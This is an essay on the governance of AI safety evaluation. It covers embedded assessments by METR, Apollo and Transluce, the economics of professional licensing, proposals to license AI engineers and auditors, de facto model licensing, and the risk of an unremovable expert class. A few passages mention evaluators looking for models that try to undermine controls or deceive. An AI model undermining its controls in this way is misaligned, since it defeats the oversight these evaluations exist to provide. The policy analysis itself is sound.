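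Three weeks later, two reports showed how these terms worked in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the removal and list much of what was missing, but readers had to take its word for what the evidence showed.

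In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. But METR disagreed with the company by saying publicly that those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This is better evidence of independence than any promise in a contract, though one disagreement does not show what would happen if METR called a model too dangerous to release.

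OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The terms cover disputes, conflicts of interest, "cool off" periods and the timing of publication. Six people from Apollo would spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what it could not see or do. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff would check the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

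Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) made the same criticism but welcomed the program because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

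### Which settlement is this?

None of these organizations describes its agreements in Abbott's terms, so the comparison is an inference. The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to subordination, since OpenAI supplied the materials and had to approve the report. The autumn agreements are closer to advisory control, because METR and the other assessors can examine a company's work and tell the public what they think, but the company decides what to do about it. Doctors had a similar role in English criminal trials after the M'Naghten case.

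The evaluators also do different jobs, with Apollo looking for subversion and Transluce checking OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had to agree to each part, so the evaluators did not divide the work on their own. American auditors have a stronger position because public companies must have an audit. AI evaluators have a few powerful buyers who can do without them, and the same market position kept engineers from closing their profession.

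It is unclear whether the companies or the evaluators have done more to hold back outside evaluation. In an earlier online discussion, one participant from the companies' side argued that no outside organization could yet carry out a real audit. Someone from METR's side replied that the companies' reluctance to share information was the bigger obstacle, and added that METR did not want to discourage competitors, as a profession trying to close its ranks would.

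The companies may close this work to outsiders without meaning to. Probably no more than a few dozen people have worked inside a company under these agreements so far, and they are learning things that no course or published paper can teach. If governments and other companies later look for experienced evaluators, they will turn to these people. Experience inside an AI company could then become the field's real credential, and the companies would decide who gets it.

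## Would licensing AI engineers and auditors protect the public?

If AI companies end up deciding who gets the experience that counts, a government could create a competing public credential. Several organizations already certify people who audit AI systems. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the American law professor Chinmayi Sharma goes further and proposes requiring a license for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Since the 1960s, economists have studied when clients benefit from rules about who may serve them, and their work is a good starting point for judging both ideas.

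### Why clients may need a minimum standard

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of second-hand cars. The seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them, the average car on sale gets worse, and buyers offer less. Akerlof counted the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the institutions that can stop this decline. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, had already attributed the special features of the medical market to uncertainty about who will fall ill and whether a treatment will work.

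A small example shows how a minimum standard can help. Suppose practitioners' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each could earn an amount equal to her quality in other work, and clients value her service at one and a half times that amount, so every practitioner is worth hiring. But clients cannot tell practitioners apart and will pay only for average quality. If everyone works, the average is 0.5 and clients pay 0.75. Practitioners better than 0.75 then leave, which lowers the average to 0.375 and the price to about 0.56. The price keeps falling by a quarter each round until nobody is working.

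If a law bars anyone with quality below 1/3 and everyone above that line works, average quality is 2/3 and clients pay 1.0, so even the best practitioner is willing to stay. The total gain, which is what the services are worth to clients minus what the practitioners could have earned elsewhere, is then 0.222. It would be 0.25 if clients could see quality for themselves.

| Minimum quality | Price | Share of practitioners working | Total gain |
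|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trade | 0% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.080 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.222 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 40% | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 1.43 | 10% | 0.048 |

A minimum of 0.2 is too low to keep the best practitioners in the market. A minimum of 0.6 shuts out people clients would gladly hire, and the total gain falls to 0.16. But practitioners who would still qualify prefer 0.6 because it raises the price from 1.0 to 1.2. They make up 60 percent of those working under the lower standard, so they would win a vote. The economist Hayne Leland concluded in 1979 that minimum standards can make a market work better in some cases, but that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

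In this example, a certificate would do as much good as a license. If a trusted body certified everyone above 1/3 and let the others practice too, clients would pay certified practitioners 1.0 and the market for the rest would collapse as before. A license does more than a certificate when clients ignore or misread the certificate, or when bad work hurts people who did not choose the practitioner, as when Friedman's doctor sets off an epidemic. Much of the harm people fear from AI would fall on such third parties, so the economic case for requiring licenses is stronger for AI than for barbering.

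### What licensing has done to prices and quality

About one in five American workers holds a license, and states often differ on which jobs require one. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, but Wisconsin does not. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used such differences to estimate the effects of licensing. They looked for occupations in which an unusually large or small share of a state's workers had licenses, given how common licenses were in that occupation nationally and in that state overall.

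Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raised wages by 15 percent and cut employment by 29 percent. Clients valued licensed workers more, but this offset only about 80 percent of the price increase. Higher wages offset about 60 percent of workers' cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the occupation's surplus, the total benefit that workers and clients get from dealing with each other, by about 12 percent.

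Workers bore 70 percent of that loss, but practitioners may still gain from the licenses they lobby for. Kleiner and Soltas point out that new licensing laws may exempt people already in the occupation, so that the loss falls on those who enter later.

These estimates come from jobs that some states license and others do not, so they are weak evidence about medicine or law, which every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas did find that licensing raised clients' valuation more in occupations that more states licensed. In a plausible extrapolation to occupations licensed everywhere, the valuation would rise by 50 percent, enough to make the license worthwhile. Kleiner and Soltas also assumed that bad work harms only the client, which is a fair simplification for opticians but a poor one for AI, so their estimate of a 12 percent loss is a poor guide to the effect of licensing AI engineers.

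*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than a million requests on an American website where customers describe a home repair job and tradespeople send quotes. Tradespeople could upload proof of a license, but the site displayed it only after checking it, typically about six days later. This delay let the researchers compare the same tradesperson's success just before and just after customers could see the license. Displaying the license made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, while a first customer review clearly raised it. In a separate survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1 percent put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

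Strict rules might benefit even customers who pay no attention to licenses, so Farronato and colleagues also compared states, scoring each state's rules for each occupation on things like fees, exams and required experience. Rules that were stricter by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, were associated with 2.2 percent fewer quotes and 3.2 percent higher prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices were about 21 percent higher. Customers were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the site again under stricter rules. Farronato and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusions about competition, price and satisfaction in the journal version.

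A five-star review is weak evidence of safety, however. A customer can see that a roofer was punctual and tidy but may not learn for years that he ignored a basic precaution. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data could miss such hidden faults, as well as mistakes that are very rare and very serious. AI safety is mostly concerned with these kinds of failure.

### The midwives

Early laws on midwives provide some of the best evidence that licensing can save lives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 American states and at least a dozen towns and cities began requiring midwives to have a license. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared places that had adopted these laws with places that had not yet done so, and found that the laws reduced deaths among mothers by 7 to 8 percent. Early in the century, roughly 700 American mothers died for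 every 100,000 live births, so a reduction of that size would mean about 50 fewer deaths for every 100,000 births.

Doctors and midwives were also learning more about hygiene in those years, which could have produced the same pattern. To test this, Anderson and colleagues looked at deaths from tetanus and from blood poisoning unrelated to childbirth. Better hygiene in general should have reduced these deaths too, but they showed no link to the midwifery laws. The result is fairly convincing, and it agrees with the fall in deaths after the weak medical schools closed.

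The requirements were sometimes very light. California, Washington and Wisconsin made midwives graduate from a recognized school and pass an examination, but Mississippi required no examination and judged applicants on qualities such as character, cleanliness and intelligence. These laws saved lives, but midwives did not ask for them, and the doctors who campaigned for them had mixed motives. Doctors and health officials blamed midwives for infections in childbirth, and some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery. Studies from the time suggest that mothers did worse with a doctor than with a trained midwife, partly because doctors carried infections from other patients and used forceps too readily.

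Midwifery was also unusually easy to regulate. One person attended a birth at home and was responsible for it, officials counted the deaths, and simple precautions could prevent many of them. Large teams build advanced AI systems, and nobody has an agreed list of precautions that would make them safe.

### Who sits on the board

Leland's prediction was about professions that set their own standards, as most American professions do. For *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, examined the laws governing 1,790 state licensing boards. The laws required about 85 percent of the boards to have a majority of members active in the occupation they regulated.

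Allensworth spent several years attending board meetings in Tennessee. Her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025) describes boards that were strict with applicants and with people who worked without a license, such as hair braiders, but lenient with professionals who already had one. Doctors who had endangered patients by prescribing opioids recklessly got repeated chances to keep practicing. Board members were largely volunteers with their own practices to run, and they sympathized with colleagues who stood to lose a livelihood. Allensworth blames this more than corruption for the leniency. She wants to abolish many licenses and reduce practitioners' control over those the public needs.

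Allensworth's book adds the problem of removing bad practitioners, which the simple model leaves out. The model assumes that a practitioner's quality never changes, so all the protection comes from testing people before they enter the profession. In practice, some practitioners get worse or turn out to have been bad all along. A board can therefore set its standard for entry too high and its standard for staying too low, and both errors benefit its members. Meetings in one state cannot show how common this is, and Allensworth had no comparable set of boards without a practitioner majority. But British doctors had the same trouble disciplining colleagues, under quite different rules.

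### A license for AI engineers

Sharma bases her case for licensing on bad engineering that already happens. During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course. A review of 62 tools found none fit for clinical use, and many had basic faults in their data or testing. She wants a federal body to license the people who build commercial AI products, after approved training and a test of competence. The profession would write detailed technical and ethical standards, and an engineer who broke them could face a malpractice suit or lose the license. Academic and open-source research would need no license.

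Sharma also thinks a license would let engineers refuse their employers' orders. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if the result would be malpractice. Likewise, she argues, Meta could not make its engineers publish the most capable models for anyone to download if the profession had forbidden it. An engineer who quit would keep the license and could show it to investors in a new company.

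To decide who is responsible in a large team, Sharma looks to the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer argued that each colleague had been responsible for his own part of the design. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for the whole structure. Under Sharma's plan, whoever gives an AI product final approval would be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

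I think the seal is the most useful part of the plan, because without it companies can spread a decision over so many people that no one person is responsible for it.

 It would also still work if AI systems did most of the programming, since a person would have to sign.

The right to refuse is less secure, because it protects the public only if the employer cannot find another license holder who will agree. Sharma wants courts to judge engineers by the customary practice of their field, noting that following a respectable minority view is not malpractice. That standard is fair to honest engineers in a young science, but it means a company could often find a qualified engineer who sincerely approved of its plan. A license would help most against orders that nearly everyone in the field condemns, such as an order to hide a failed test. Even then it might not be enough, because Arthur Andersen's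 accountants were licensed when they approved Enron's books.

Large employers also have reason to seek an exemption for their own staff, like the one that left most Texas software engineers outside the licensing law. Sharma's exemption for research could cause a similar problem. If it covered models that a company trains and uses internally, the license requirement would not apply to some of the systems that worry safety researchers most.

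Other critics think the field is too young for licensing. The legal scholar Bryan Choi, whose work Sharma discusses, doubts that AI engineers should have a professional standard of care when they do not yet agree on good practice. The Association for Computing Machinery made much the same objection to licensing software engineers. Sharma replies that the field's immaturity is a reason to act, because licensing would force it to develop standards. It might, but a compulsory standard can also protect bad practice, as when early American medical licenses went to doctors who bled their patients.

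She answers the concern about monopoly by quoting a 2018 article that found too little theory and evidence behind the case against licensing. Studies of wages and home repairs published since then have weakened that reply. Her practical safeguards are better. She would put as many outsiders as practicing engineers on the board, fund it properly, open its disciplinary process to the public and perhaps let the Federal Trade Commission enforce its standards. She also relies on antitrust law, citing the Supreme Court's ruling against North Carolina's dental board. But that ruling concerned a state board and she proposes a federal one, so the same check might not apply.

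### Certificates for auditors

People who check AI systems for a living often call their work AI assurance, which covers audits, risk assessments and attempts to make a system misbehave. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who do this work, write its standards or train others for it. The study was a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and the Center for Democracy and Technology in the United States.

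Nearly all of the 15 favored some kind of certification or accreditation. They broadly agreed that an auditor needs technical knowledge, a grasp of the law and experience in managing risk, but disagreed on who should do the certifying, and many suggested their own organization. Fifteen people are too few to represent a whole field, and those who sell certificates have an interest in favoring them. The disagreement is more informative than the support, because it suggests that no group yet controls this jurisdiction.

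BABL AI and ForHumanity already train and certify AI auditors, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals has a course and certificate in AI governance. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates imply real ability and others just look nice, and that it is hard to know which are which. The lemons problem therefore applies to certifiers too. Experienced auditors may also see no need for a certificate, so having one could come to mark an auditor as a beginner.

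Certificates need standards to test against, and the interviewees had doubts about those too. One complained that a company could satisfy some parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, with either hardly any effort or an enormous amount. Others criticized New York City's law on AI hiring tools. It requires an independent audit that compares how a tool treats different groups, but a tool can treat every group equally and still be inaccurate. Some thought a flawed standard was a useful start, while others feared it would turn audits into paperwork.

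A general certificate could make things worse. Groves and colleagues warn that an auditor with general training might approve a system for a bank or hospital without understanding the dangers specific to that setting. They recommend separate tracks for different specialties. Skills also go out of date quickly, since testing the newest models takes different abilities from testing older prediction software.

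One interviewee wanted the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which already accredits medical laboratories, to oversee firms that assess AI. The British government has chosen a slower route. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) favored professional certification in the long run but judged the field unready for it. The government planned to convene interested organizations to write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills an auditor needs. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. This order is sensible, though the organizations that take part will have a large say in who qualifies later.

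Whether a certificate helps depends largely on who buys the audit. In the lemons example, clients want quality but cannot see it. A bank choosing an AI product is in that position, and it has reason to prefer a good auditor because it will suffer if the product fails. But an AI company paying for an audit of its own model may prefer an easy one, particularly if the main danger is to other people. A certificate cannot make such a company choose the best auditor. That would take a legal duty to have the audit, and probably someone other than the company to pick or inspect the auditor, as is already the case for American public companies.

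### Licensing the model instead

Instead of licensing engineers, a government can require permission to release a particular AI system. Other fields use both methods. A doctor needs a license to prescribe, and a drug needs approval before anyone can prescribe it. In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) opposed licensing companies or products, arguing that it would strengthen the leading companies. A large company can afford an approval process more easily than a small one. But a personal license would do little to help an engineer compete with the leading AI companies, because the engineer would still have to pay for the computers needed to train an advanced model.

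The United States moved toward licensing AI models in 2026 without passing a licensing law. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

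This arrangement avoids some of the faults of professional boards. Officials decide, so no group of practitioners can use it to keep out competitors. The officials also examine the system that might do harm, not its makers' qualifications. But a company needs to know what it must do to pass. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November 2026, so nobody outside can check whether the requirements are relevant and attainable, as *Dent* required of medical licensing. A government with that much discretion could delay a model because the model is dangerous or because officials dislike the company, and the public could not easily tell which.

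Approval at release also comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use, a weakness Apollo Research saw in testing only finished models. A license required before those stages would deal with this, but officials would have to judge a system that did not yet exist. They would probably rely on the company's record, security and testing plans.

Licensing AI models still requires experts. Someone has to examine the system and tell officials what it can do, and most people able to do that belong to the small field that a professional license would cover.

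### When failures are rare or hidden

A license can protect people by keeping out those who are likely to do bad work and by removing those who have done it. Both depend on being able to recognize bad work. The midwifery laws could work this way because deaths in childbirth were common enough to count. Any competent statistician could also have found many of the faults in the Covid-19 tools before a hospital used the tools. A required standard for medical AI could do a lot of good against ordinary errors like these.

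It is much harder to measure whether licensing prevents catastrophic failures. Suppose that one AI project in 1,000 ends in a serious accident, and that licensing the engineers would cut this to one in 2,000. If we watched 1,000 projects of each kind, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing no accidents in either group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, we would need about 47,000 projects of each kind. Only a few companies build the most advanced systems, so nobody will ever have data on that many projects. A licensing board could require useless training for decades, or drop a requirement that was saving lives, without finding out.

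Revoking a license after a failure also does less good in AI than in medicine. When a board takes away a careless surgeon's license, it protects all the patients he would have treated later. But if the first failure of an AI system is a catastrophe, discipline comes too late for most of the people it was meant to protect, and the threat of it deters engineers only if they think a board would catch them before anything went wrong.

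A board could still judge conduct that leaves a record. It may be unable to tell whether an engineer's estimate of a very small risk was right, but it can find out whether she ran the tests she reported, disclosed the bad results and examined the system she signed for. Dishonesty is easier to prove than poor judgment about a rare event, and an examination on today's methods would not screen out dishonest engineers.

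Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence, because they happen far more often than disasters. Sharma points to aviation, where professional associations encourage airlines and manufacturers to share reports of safety incidents and use them to revise procedures. AI companies have been reluctant to do the same. A law could require whoever signs for a model to report such incidents to a public body, whether or not that person needs a license to work.

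## How could AI safety experts become impossible to remove?

Officials who depend on AI experts to tell them what a system can do may also depend on experts to tell them whether the experts are any good. A reasonable respect for expertise could then lead to a group that nobody outside it can dismiss. The argument might go like this:

1. Advanced AI can do irreparable harm.
2. Only trained people can judge whether an AI system is safe.
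3. Only trained people can judge who is trained.
4. Those who can judge should decide. The experts therefore control advanced AI and choose their own successors.
5. Removing the experts requires a finding that they have failed, and by steps 2 and 3 only they can make one. Nobody else can therefore remove them.

This is a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below defends all of it. But most people who work on AI safety would accept step 1, and doctors and lawyers have long relied on versions of steps 2 and 3.

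### Can outsiders tell when experts have failed?

Step 1 is plausible for some future systems but false for most existing ones. If a chatbot gives someone bad tax advice, a court can remedy the damage. The argument therefore applies only to the most dangerous systems, though a profession that controlled those might later claim authority over milder problems, as psychiatrists did with ordinary unhappiness. Opponents can also use Step 1, because permanent control by the wrong people would be irreparable too.

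Step 2 combines a technical question, what a system will do, with a political one, which harms matter. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American proposals for safe AI. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights emphasizes harms from ordinary use, such as discrimination. California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, aimed to prevent mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet one proposal's standards and fail the other's, and training in computer science doesn't equip anyone to decide which proposal is right.

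Even on technical questions, people often choose sensibly among experts whose skills they lack. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on a book by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without having laid any. Outsiders can also look at credentials and track records, though some experts have no credentials and people new to the debate have no track record.

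Track records are most useful for judging experts when results come quickly and everyone can see them. *Expertise and punditry* (2017), by the economist John Quiggin, uses election forecasting as its example for telling experts from pundits. Catastrophes are too rare to test AI safety experts' estimates this way. But the experts also make smaller predictions, such as whether a safeguard will hold for a month after release, and outsiders can record how often those are right.

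A claim that a system is dangerous is usually much easier to check than a claim that it is safe. One successful misuse that other people can repeat proves the danger, while proof of safety has to meet Navaie's worst-case standard. So step 2 is strong when experts call a system safe but weak when outsiders say the experts were wrong, and step 5 depends on the second case. Anyone who gets an approved model to do something its evaluators said it could not do has found a failure, whatever their training.

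Someone looking for a failure in a model needs access to it, and may find the failure too late. Experts can also fail by being too cautious, which is harder to prove because nobody can demonstrate the benefits of a system the experts never allowed.

### Who chose the first experts?

If only trained people can recognize trained people, nobody could have recognized the first ones. Either outsiders chose them, which means outsiders can recognize training, or they chose themselves and the public has only their word that they were trained. Quiggin thinks a problem like this defeats any plan for rule by the well informed, because somebody must settle "who gets to decide who gets to decide".

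Outsiders have often been able to decide who counts as an expert, as with Germany's state examinations and America's separate boards for rival schools of medicine. The officials needed experts as examiners, but they did not have to accept one group's view of who was an expert.

P2P Foundation's *Experts* reproduces the American philosopher Stephen Turner's list of kinds of expert. Nearly everyone in a society recognizes the expertise of doctors and physicists, while only the members of a sect recognize that of its theologians. If step 3 were true of AI safety, the public could not tell which of these kinds of expert it was dealing with.

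Turner (2019), in *Massive Error*, also doubts that science would make better decisions if it relied on one big barrier to becoming a "qualified" scientist instead of having reviewers and grant committees examine each idea. He does not idealize the people who make such decisions, noting that the radio astronomer Bernard Lovell campaigned against funding for DNA research because he thought it was oversold and less important than his own work. But a reviewer's mistake affects one project and may be corrected by another reviewer later, whereas a mistake in the definition of "qualified" can shut out the people who would have noticed it.

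### Advising and deciding

In step 4, experts go from knowing to deciding. In a lecture published by Gresham College (2024), the political theorist Melissa Lane compares experts to ships' captains, who know where a ship can go and where it will run aground. That knowledge does not settle the destination, which is for democratic politics to decide. Lane warns against both rejecting experts altogether and deferring to them so much that they replace democratic judgment.

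Suppose experts estimate that an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and will probably speed up medical research. Deciding whether to accept that risk is like choosing a ship's destination, which is not up to the captain. Experts would still have some power, just as a captain may refuse to leave harbor in a storm. A power to stop an AI system in an emergency is therefore easier to defend than a power to decide what it is for. The difference disappears if the experts can declare an emergency whenever they like and nobody else can end it.

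In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, Turner (2001) distinguishes two worries about expertise in a democracy. One is that unequal knowledge makes citizens' rule a sham. The other is that a state cannot stay neutral in public debate if it pays for experts' opinions and gives them special status. Some critics conclude that expert power and democracy are incompatible. Turner thinks they can coexist in principle, partly because experts' authority ultimately rests on the people, who accept or reject their claims, and many claims to expertise are not accepted.

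The Book Review's *In the Name of Reason* describes a related argument from one of Turner's books, that science does not conflict with democracy because its methods are public and transparent. This argument is weaker for AI safety than for physics, because much of the evidence about advanced AI is neither public nor transparent. When a company removes the most informative evidence from an evaluator's report, as Anthropic did with METR's, readers cannot weigh the claim themselves and can only decide whether to trust the evaluator.

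Step 5 would be true only if somebody made it a rule. Voters can dismiss a government without proving that it failed, and if an expert board served fixed terms, its members could also be replaced without such proof. But if step 3 were true, the replacements would have to come from the same profession and have the old members' approval, so voters could only exchange one member of the profession for another.

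The argument therefore does not prove that experts must become impossible to remove, but in practice they could if outsiders rarely saw the systems, failures stayed hidden, and the law put the burden of proof on critics.

### The case for a closed profession

Eliot Freidson saw both the dangers of professional power and the need for it. A reviewer of his *Profession of Medicine* (1970) wrote that Freidson wondered whether expertise was becoming "a mask for privilege and power". In *Professionalism* (2001), Freidson defended professional control as a third way of organizing work. Consumers control work in a free market, managers control it in a bureaucracy, and specialized workers control their own work in an ideal profession.

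*Professionalism, the Third Logic* (2023), a summary of Freidson's later book, reports his argument that disciplines cannot exist without social closure. A degree of monopoly keeps a discipline's knowledge and skill from being diluted, and credentials maintain the monopoly. In *Professionalism*, Freidson concludes that attacks on the professions threaten their ethical independence more than their privileges. By ethical independence he means professionals' freedom to resist when somebody wants to use their knowledge only for profit and efficiency.

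This is a good argument for closing the AI safety profession, because many of its experts work for companies with a lot of money at stake. Suppose a company wants an expert to approve a reckless plan, and each expert independently has a 90 percent chance of refusing. If the company can ask 20 experts in turn, it has an 88 percent chance of finding one who agrees. If the profession instead makes one judgment that binds all its members, with the same 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance of approval falls to 10 percent.

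In the open field, however, about 18 of the 20 experts would think the plan was reckless and could say so publicly. In the closed one, the profession has a 10 percent chance of approving the plan, and its members would then have to accept the decision. So a closed profession is safer when a company needs only one expert's approval, but if the company has to answer its critics, an open field is safer.

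Closure has other advantages. Closing weak medical schools and licensing midwives probably saved lives, and an incompetent AI evaluator could also do harm. Some knowledge about AI is dangerous, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards, and a smaller group is less likely to leak it.

But Freidson was defending workers' control over their own work. A surgeon decides how to operate, but whether to have the operation is up to the patient. In Hughes's terms, Freidson's defense supports a license better than a mandate, and stewardship of advanced AI would be a very broad mandate.

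### How control of AI differs from a market monopoly

Customers can sometimes escape a monopoly by leaving, as London's merchants did when they took their disputes away from the courts. Individuals cannot opt out of the risk from an AI system that endangers everyone, so the public must accept or refuse that risk as a whole.

Unlike a patient's diagnosis, an unreleased AI model may get no second opinion, because the company chooses who examines it. Few people could give one anyway. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an article for the news site Axios, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to attack the leading models in search of weaknesses. If so, no other part of the American government can properly check its conclusions. A group this small can also keep outsiders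 out without schools, ratings or a licensing law, since its members can recommend people they know.

AI safety experts are less secure in their positions than doctors, because an AI company could stop working with an evaluator even if the public had no power to dismiss them. If the company uses its power to get favorable judgments, that may be worse for the public than being unable to remove evaluators itself.

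Controlling advanced AI may also make the controllers more powerful. Medical licenses, by contrast, raised doctors' incomes but never gave doctors the means to overpower the legislature that granted the licenses.

### Howard's warning

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, raised this concern in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose authors included many people with links to OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models, enforced by a supervisory authority or by licenses.

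Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can make a computer that criminals cannot use. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot. But people with the full model can study it, adapt it and use it to build better ones, so their lead over everyone else grows. Howard feared that an "undemocratic licensing board" would decide who could join them and might become the most powerful group in the world. Officials who did not understand AI would have to defer to the industry, and the arrangement might be impossible to undo.

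He preferred to regulate risky uses of AI and to make companies disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted powerful models to be open, so that many more people could find threats and defend against them.

Supporters of licensing can answer two of Howard's arguments. He claimed that developing a model cannot do harm, because the model has to be used first, but Apollo Research has warned about failures during training and internal use. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2043. AI has since advanced far faster than that estimate implied.

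In a seminar, defenders of the white paper also asked Howard whether he would still favor releasing a system that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the vote. He answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. That may be true of most systems, but a policy of openness has to deal with the exceptions, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. A co-author has since agreed that the white paper should have said more about the concentration of power.

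Howard's argument also has an internal difficulty. He thought restrictions would fail because thieves could copy a model and any large company could spend $100 million to train its own. But if full models spread that easily, the licensing board would have little power. He would probably answer that the models would spread to criminals, corporations and governments while ordinary people still had only the restricted service. This danger is real, but it differs from rule by a licensing board, and a board that took theft seriously might reduce it.

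His warning about reversibility holds up better. The American states that repealed their medical licensing laws could restore them a few decades later, and neither decision settled who would govern. A decision about who controls the most capable AI might be impossible to reverse.

### If the profession closes

The numbered argument describes a profession that takes control for itself, but this could happen without anyone planning a monopoly. It could start with a serious accident, after which a legislature requires a qualified evaluator to approve any powerful model. Legislators would naturally ask the existing evaluators what "qualified" should mean. The evaluators might recommend experience with unreleased models, which is a sensible requirement that hardly anyone else could meet. They would then staff the board that admitted newcomers, heard complaints and advised on changes to the law.

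This currently seems the least likely of the three scenarios discussed here. AI safety experts face a few powerful buyers, as engineers do in Larson's account, and they disagree about what safety means. A law requiring expert approval would remove the first obstacle by forcing companies to buy their services. It might also reduce the disagreement, because rival groups would have a market worth sharing.

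### If a company closes and borrows the profession's authority

Without waiting for a law, a company could keep its best model to itself on safety grounds, invite a few respected experts to examine it, and cite their approval whenever someone objected. Even if the experts were completely honest, the company would have chosen them, decided what they saw and kept the power to ignore them. The experts would be able to judge the model but not decide what to do with it, and their reputation would protect the people who made that decision.

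Turner's list includes a similar category, which P2P Foundation describes as experts who address the public with support from influential parties that want people to accept the experts' opinions. Howard's point about access also applies, because a company with the full model knows more about it than any government trying to regulate the company. VandeHei observed in December 2026 that the leading AI companies still secured and policed themselves.

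Competition makes this kind of closure less stable, since each company has a reason to publicize its rivals' failures. The closure would be more stable if all the companies relied on the same few evaluators, or if one company got so far ahead that its rivals could no longer judge what its models can do.

### If a state names the permitted experts

A government can also decide who may do the work, and in 2026 the United States took steps in that direction in cryptography, the study of codes. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and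 confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published on December 5 did not announce a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

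The NSA was considering much broader rules, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that people in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency might see significant findings first. One of them said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own research. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, but VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all the companies had.

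Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, objected to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She welcomed closer coordination with security agencies and accepted that researchers should be careful about what they disclose, but she distinguished that caution from slowing discovery itself. Cryptography became strong through decades of open research in which people tried to break one another's systems, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as her article discloses. The joint statement cited her argument to defend the companies' own testing.

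The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that nobody could "maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. VandeHei also thought the officials were being sensible.

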